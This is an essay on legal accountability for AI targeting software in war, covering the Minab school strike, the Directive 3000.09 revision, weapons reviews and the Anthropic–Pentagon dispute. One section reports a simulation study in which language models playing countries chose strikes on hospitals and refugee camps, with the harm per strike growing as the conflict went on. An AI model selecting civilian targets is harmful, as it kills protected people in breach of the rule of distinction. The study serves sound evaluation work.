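In his 2023 article on "the human" in the critique of autonomous weapons, Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics hold these weapons to a standard that human soldiers do not meet. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no war crime, and neither does one who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller argues that an accountability gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. He expects machines to misidentify fewer targets, which would mean fewer deaths for which nobody is held responsible.

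Bo agrees that the law already leaves many civilian deaths unpunished, but does not think this is inevitable. In her view, people often use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole targeting process, such as a database that nobody updates. A state could correct these failures, so it should not treat them as bad luck.

She also doubts that anyone can compare the two gaps. Militaries publish too little about human targeting errors to provide a benchmark, and there is no agreed acceptable error rate for a machine. Most systems combine people and software, which makes it hard to assign an error to either. People label the training data and choose the features, and the software then affects what an officer sees. If the captain approves the driver as a target because the training data wrongly included a rescue worker, the people who built the list and the software contributed to his error.

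Heller is right that a gap is not enough to condemn a weapon. A weapon that reduced wrongful deaths from 100 to ten would be an improvement even if nobody answered for the ten. But his tank example does not fit the captain's case well. The soldier in the example has looked at the vehicle and formed a false belief about it, while the captain may believe only that the driver is on a list and that most people on it are fighters. He knows that some are not and has not tried to find out whether this man is one of them, so the excuse of an honest mistake is weaker.

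Bo expects criminal law to move towards punishing people who fail to supervise these systems, with guilt depending on the risks they could foresee. This would make it easier to convict the captain, but could also put too much of the blame on him. She cites research on aviation accidents which found that pilots continued to take the blame as automated systems controlled more of the flight. A captain with 20 seconds for each name is in a similar position, because somebody else set the pace. She asks how the law should adapt but offers no finished rule. When she wrote the essay, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

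### Was Minab a war crime?

The UN mission, a panel of independent experts chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the school was a war crime. The mission is not a court, and its "reasonable grounds" standard is enough to justify an investigation but is well below the proof required for a conviction.

According to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target worse than negligence. It concluded that the United States had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as also concluding that the United States acted "wilfully", with recklessness as the mental element. The mission therefore used the standard that the Yugoslavia tribunal took from the Protocol. The ICC's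 judges have rejected that standard, and the United States has not joined the court.

Anzalone also writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school. Its forces did aim at the building, but the mission did not find that anyone wanted to kill children. President Trump's statement in June that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school therefore does not answer the charge of recklessness.

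It is less clear who was reckless. A state can be responsible because one office had a fact that another needed, but a criminal court must judge each person by what that person knew. The analyst who recognised the school about seven years earlier did not order the strike. If the planners never saw the analyst's note, they may have been negligent, but the analyst's knowledge does not make them reckless. The warnings that users reportedly ignored matter more. If the officer who approved the target saw a warning that its record was out of date and went ahead without a new image, that would be strong evidence of recklessness.

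The crime the mission named, launching an indiscriminate attack, also does not fit the facts well. The Asser Institute distinguishes indiscriminate attacks from those wilfully directed against civilians, and describes the strike as apparently a direct attack based on outdated intelligence. A precise missile strike on the intended building is an unusual example of an indiscriminate attack. The mission's label is easier to defend if the attackers did not care whether the building was military, which again depends on what they knew.

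Several lawyers find the mission's case incomplete. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's analysis, although the writer has "no doubt" that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The mission could not obtain some of the missing evidence because Washington did not reply. Trumbull (2026) argues more generally in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law is not suited to giving the public the immediate clarity it wants after an attack kills civilians.

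The finding against the United States as a state is much stronger than the case against any individual. A recent satellite image would have shown the school, so checking was almost certainly feasible. Failing to check broke the duty to verify targets, even if the officers were sincere.

An article in Lawfare argues that investigators should consider whether Pete Hegseth's cuts to civilian-protection staff helped to cause the strike. That is a sensible question for an inquiry, but a finding that they did would not be enough to convict him under the rules on superior responsibility. Prosecutors would still have to show that a subordinate committed a crime and that Hegseth knew of it or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to it.

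### What about the company?

The company that built the driver's software knows how it trained the program and how often the program failed in tests. It may not know the threshold the colonel set, the names on the list or what the captain checked. How much it could foresee depends on how closely it works with the military after delivery, for example by updating the software or stationing engineers with the unit.

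The company has a good defence if it tested its program at a threshold of 80, found that 5% of the marked people were civilians, and warned the military not to go lower, but the colonel set the threshold at 50 to get more names. Its defence is much weaker if its engineers knew that the training list included rescue workers, expected the program to mark others like them, and said nothing, because the driver's death was then a foreseeable result of a known defect.

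In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that he knew would be used to make mustard gas. Targeting software has lawful uses, so to convict its developers, a prosecutor would need evidence that they knew about the crimes and helped anyway. The ICC can try a company's staff but not the company, and it requires that a person who assists a crime does so for the purpose of facilitating it. Selling software for profit while knowing that customers may misuse it would probably not meet that test.

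A civil lawsuit does not require proof of a war crime, but it has its own obstacles. Under a 1988 US Supreme Court decision, a military contractor is protected from claims over a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers known only to the contractor. A company may struggle to show that the government approved such specifications for a program that learned its own rules. But the family would need the contract, the test results and any warnings to challenge the defence, and the government can ask a court to keep these documents secret. The company can also argue that the colonel's choice of threshold and the captain's approval caused the death, not its software.

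### Which records would show who caused the death?

After Minab, Amnesty International UK's *USA/Iran* called for investigators to examine how AI may have been used to gather intelligence, choose targets and take precautions. Interviews alone cannot establish this, because few officers will remember one name out of hundreds. In the driver's case, investigators would need records from the day of the strike.

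| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The version of the model and its training data | Whether rescue workers on the training list raised the driver's score |
| The data about the driver and his score | Whether a record was wrong, such as a phone assigned to the wrong man |
| Every change of threshold, with the name of whoever ordered it | Whether he was on the list only because someone had lowered the threshold |
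| What appeared on each person's screen, and for how long | Whether the captain saw a warning or opened the evidence |
| Orders and messages about the number of targets | Whether he was free to refuse |

Investigators need to know which version of the model was used, because developers may update a program within days. If a newer version gives the driver a low score, that doesn't explain why the old one marked him. A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, so investigators need the original summary that the captain read.

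With these records, investigators can test some causes. If the driver's score was 60 and the colonel had lowered the threshold from 70 to 50 the day before, that change put the driver on the list. If his score was 85, he would have been on the list anyway. Investigators can also remove the rescue workers from the training data, retrain the program, and see whether the driver's score falls below the threshold. Bo warns that the inner workings of some AI models may make a causation test impossible. Retraining avoids part of this problem, because it can show that a change in the data changes the result even if nobody can explain how.

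People's decisions are harder to test. The captain can say that if he had refused to approve the driver as a target, another officer would have done so, and this may be true. If the same is true of everyone involved, a court that convicts only people whose refusal would have saved the victim will convict nobody. Courts can avoid this by asking who made a substantial contribution to the death, but they must then decide how much is substantial.

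In Minab, by contrast, the school might have survived if the analyst's correction had reached the planners, if users had heeded the warnings, or if somebody had compared the target's record with a recent image. Everyone responsible for one of these failures can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented the strike. A log of who saw the warnings could show whether the officer who approved the target ignored a warning or never received one, but it would not settle how to divide the blame.

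## Which rules and safeguards apply, and which are proposed?

Beyond the general law on attacks, most of the rules states have written for military AI concern autonomous weapons. Many of these rules don't cover software like Maven or Lavender, because it only advises. In the hypothetical case of the ambulance driver, the evidence was weak, the captain spent 20 seconds on it, and nobody was clearly accountable for either failing. A useful safeguard would have to improve the evidence, give the captain more time or make somebody accountable.

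### Directive 3000.09 and its exclusions

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The 2023 version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applied when the war with Iran began. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but sets no minimum time or list of checks. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions and use data sources that the relevant staff can audit.

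Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. If developers change the algorithm or the intended targets so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon, it needs a new approval. A rule like this might have mattered in Gaza, where the junior fighters whom Lavender reportedly marked were arguably a new set of targets.

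However, the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover a program that only ranks targets on a screen. The weapon that hits the target is usually exempt from the senior review too, because the review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons. The directive defines these as weapons intended to engage only targets "selected by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). A Tomahawk missile sent to fixed coordinates, like the one that hit the school in Minab, appears to fit that definition. The directive relies on the operator's selection as the safeguard, but has no rule for the advisory software that may have shaped that selection.

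CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating targeting software itself as a weapon system. Its definition would cover "any agent", including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That condition would still exclude a program whose proposals an officer must approve. To cover Maven as the Pentagon describes it, the directive would have to apply to software that recommends specific targets, even when a person must approve them.

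### The revision of the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026) described continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

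According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI while keeping systems controllable and lines of accountability clear. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that commanders at every level remain personally accountable. That accountability helps only if commanders also know which checks they must make, because a colonel accountable for "appropriate" judgement could otherwise argue that 20 seconds spent reviewing a target was appropriate.

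Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Pete Hegseth a week later about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked what would protect people if the new text shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. He also asked how it would handle targeting recommendations from decision-support systems (DefenseScoop, 2026), the question the 2023 text leaves open.

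Congress may also set rules through a defence bill, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill's provisions would write a requirement for human judgement and some of the directive's testing rules into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. A law would be harder to change than a directive, and the incident reports would improve accountability. But the bill does not specify what human judgement involves, and its testing rules again concern fully autonomous weapons.

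### Do legal reviews of new weapons cover software that advises?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, so the article does not bind them, although the United States reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policies.

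On a narrow reading, the article covers only things that cause harm, which excludes a database. On a broader reading, "means" includes equipment that armed forces use to carry out attacks, and "method" includes the way they choose targets. The broader reading makes more sense for a program like Lavender, which reportedly had more influence on who died than a new type of bomb would have had. But this reading needs a limit, since maps and binoculars also influence attacks. A workable test would be whether the software proposes particular people or objects for attack.

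A review is limited by the information behind it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system in another. Commanders can also lower the threshold after a review, so lawyers would need to attach conditions to their approval, such as a minimum threshold and a second source for every name. Such reviews would address weak evidence, but they do little for accountability while states conduct them internally and need not publish the results.

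### Rules for buying targeting software

A military can also set conditions when it buys the software. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested US purchasing rules on a hypothetical program that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They went through the planning documents the program would need and rated the guidance for each concern. "Explicit" means the guidance gives direct instructions, and "partial" means it is relevant but too vague for offices to apply consistently.

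| Concern | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where data came from or how well people labelled it |
| Testing | Explicit | The instructions specific to AI are in supplementary guidance that an office may overlook |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
| Updates after delivery | Partial | No set drop in performance that triggers retraining or a new approval |
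| Human oversight | Partial | No required oversight plan and no point at which someone must check for one |

For comparison, Lugo and Davis applied the same steps to an ordinary flight-planning program and found the existing rules generally sufficient, which suggests that the weaknesses are specific to AI. The ratings are the judgement of one analyst with experience in defence purchasing, and the study covers written guidance, not real programs.

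The gap in human oversight is still serious. An office could apparently complete its planning without stating how many minutes a reviewer will have for each target or how the reviewer can override the software. Lugo and Davis propose a separate track for AI within the purchasing rules, with required content on data, updates and oversight. A contract could also require error rates at several thresholds and the logs that investigators would need after an unlawful strike. Purchasing rules could address all three problems before any commander is waiting for targets.

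### Testing language models on unlawful targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models choose unlawful targets. It reports 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 with each of three publicly available models. In every simulation, one model played all six invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a power plant, which serve both civilians and the military.

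| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 used only about 1.4% of those available to attack civilian targets. But each of these attacks would clearly breach the rule of distinction. The dual-use strikes were not necessarily unlawful, since a power plant can be a military objective.

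The models' strikes also became more harmful as the conflict went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use strike a typical death toll based on three past attacks, such as 10 for a power plant and 210 for a hospital. The average estimated toll rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing a model with a single question would not reveal such a trend.

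These numbers do not predict how a military system would behave. Half the options on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. Developers have since replaced all three models. The study is mainly useful for its method, which a military could apply to any model before buying it.

It also tests only one kind of failure. The information available to the models identified the hospital or refugee camp they were choosing, whereas the target records for Minab listed a school as part of a military base. A model that never selected a target identified as civilian could still recommend that school. To catch this error, testers would have to give the model outdated or conflicting records and check whether it detects the problem.

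In *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 article for Opinio Juris, Shoker and Dorsey argue that even this would be too narrow. They say testers should examine the model together with its data, its screen, the officers who use it and how fast they work. They want these tests done before deployment, with independent auditors and enough openness for public scrutiny, so that states must show a system can be used lawfully before it causes harm.

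In one of their examples, the Pentagon credits its civilian-protection centre with a map layer for Maven that shows the civilian environment. It says this layer and an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an army exercise. That saving could give reviewers more time for each target or let commanders approve more targets. The figure measures only speed, so it does not show how many schools the tools find or miss. The centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025, according to Shoker and Dorsey, so it has few people left to check this.

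### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the right to set limits

In January 2026 the Pentagon under Hegseth adopted a policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then took what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

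The Pentagon holds that the law and the chain of command should limit what the military does, and that a private company should have no veto. A commander also needs to know that a supplier will not switch off or alter a tool during an operation. CSIS argues similarly that the government should own the software that coordinates drones, so that the software doesn't depend on a chief executive's decisions. Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to control weapons without a person, and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

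The Pentagon is right that a contract is a poor place for rules this important, because the public can't vote on its terms and a competitor may accept the work without those rules. But a contract that allows "any lawful use" protects civilians only as well as the law does, and the law has few specific requirements for software that advises. A company may also know of weaknesses in its model that the customer doesn't, which is a good reason to require it to disclose test results and known failures, whoever has the final say over use.

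Courts have reached different results on two parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web (October 2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November. Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, and neither ruling settles how forces may use AI to choose targets.

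NSPM-11 has strengthened the government's position. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy, and it limits any waiver to one year.

Dorsey and Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, think the companies' "red lines" set a remarkably low bar because they draw attention to fully autonomous weapons and away from the tools that already help to select targets. Claude was reportedly used in Maven during the war with Iran, according to Human Rights Watch. The two safeguards in dispute would not have prevented a language model from summarising an outdated file on a school for an officer who then approved the strike. The dispute matters for who may refuse a use of AI, but it does little to address weak evidence or lack of time in decision support.

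### What have states agreed internationally?

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states in the talks have not agreed on a definition of these weapons. In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement in favour of "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website. The advocacy group Article 36 urged states to move to treaty negotiations at the CCW's Review Conference in late 2026, though such a treaty would not cover most advisory software.

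The UN discusses decision support separately, as part of military AI as a whole. Under a General Assembly resolution, states, companies and campaigners met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges, which could not create binding rules. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, also covers decision support. States that endorse it pledge to train staff to reduce automation bias, but it is not legally binding either. Human Rights Watch objects that the declaration's abstract language of "responsibility" may obscure duties that states already have.

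National and NATO policies are similarly vague. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove. Neither phrase specifies how long an officer should spend reviewing a named target or what evidence to look for.

The United States and China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account of the meeting said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America (November 2026) in *US, China leaders agree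 on human control of military SI...*

Neither government can hold the other to the promise without a written text. Even putting Bessent's wording in writing would change little for decision support, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds is still involved in the decision. A useful agreement would have to specify what that officer must check.

### Comparing the proposals

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and for restrictions on other autonomous weapons. For decision-support software, it wants people to keep making the judgements that the law requires. Other proposals for this software go further.

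| Proposal | What it would require | What it would improve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Human judgement in the legal decisions | Accountability | No minimum time or evidence for each target |
| Human Rights Watch | A moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting, until states guarantee human control, reliable data and a pace people can manage | Evidence, time and accountability | States can deny that AI was "the basis" |
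| Article 36 | A halt to AI target recommendations until rules exist, disclosure of tools and harm, and a right to keep personal data out of them | Evidence and accountability | An enemy state collects data without asking |
| Shoker and Dorsey | Realistic tests before deployment, independent audits and public scrutiny | Evidence, and time if testers use the real pace | Armed forces would have to open secret systems |

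A moratorium would probably not end a dispute like the one over Lavender. The Israeli military already says that its analysts examine each target independently, so it could claim to comply without changing anything. An inspector would need the records of individual decisions to test that claim. A total halt could also remove tools that reliably recognise rocket launchers, although the case against tools that score people by their contacts is much stronger.

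Article 36's right to refuse is more realistic against companies than against an enemy army. A resident of Gaza can't stop an intelligence service from intercepting calls by withdrawing consent, but a law could forbid a phone company or social network from passing on customers' data for targeting. Such a law would protect people only where the company is subject to it.

Human Rights Watch accepts that feasible precautions depend on the circumstances, but argues that a military should not be able to create time pressure and then cite it as an excuse for skipping precautions. On this argument, a military could still justify a shorter check when a launcher is about to fire, because the enemy created the urgency, but not when the pressure comes from a long list of targets produced by its own software.

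Human Rights Watch also wants the speed and scale of these systems to stay within "the cognitive capacities of users". A military could do this by limiting each reviewer's queue.

The Pentagon has resisted even limits that a supplier wrote into a contract, so it is unlikely to accept a moratorium. A narrower reform would extend the directive's rules on testing and renewed approval to software that proposes specific people or objects for attack. The Pentagon already has the procedures and would not need a treaty. The extension would improve the evidence but would not slow anyone down, so the directive would also need to state the minimum check an officer must make on each target.
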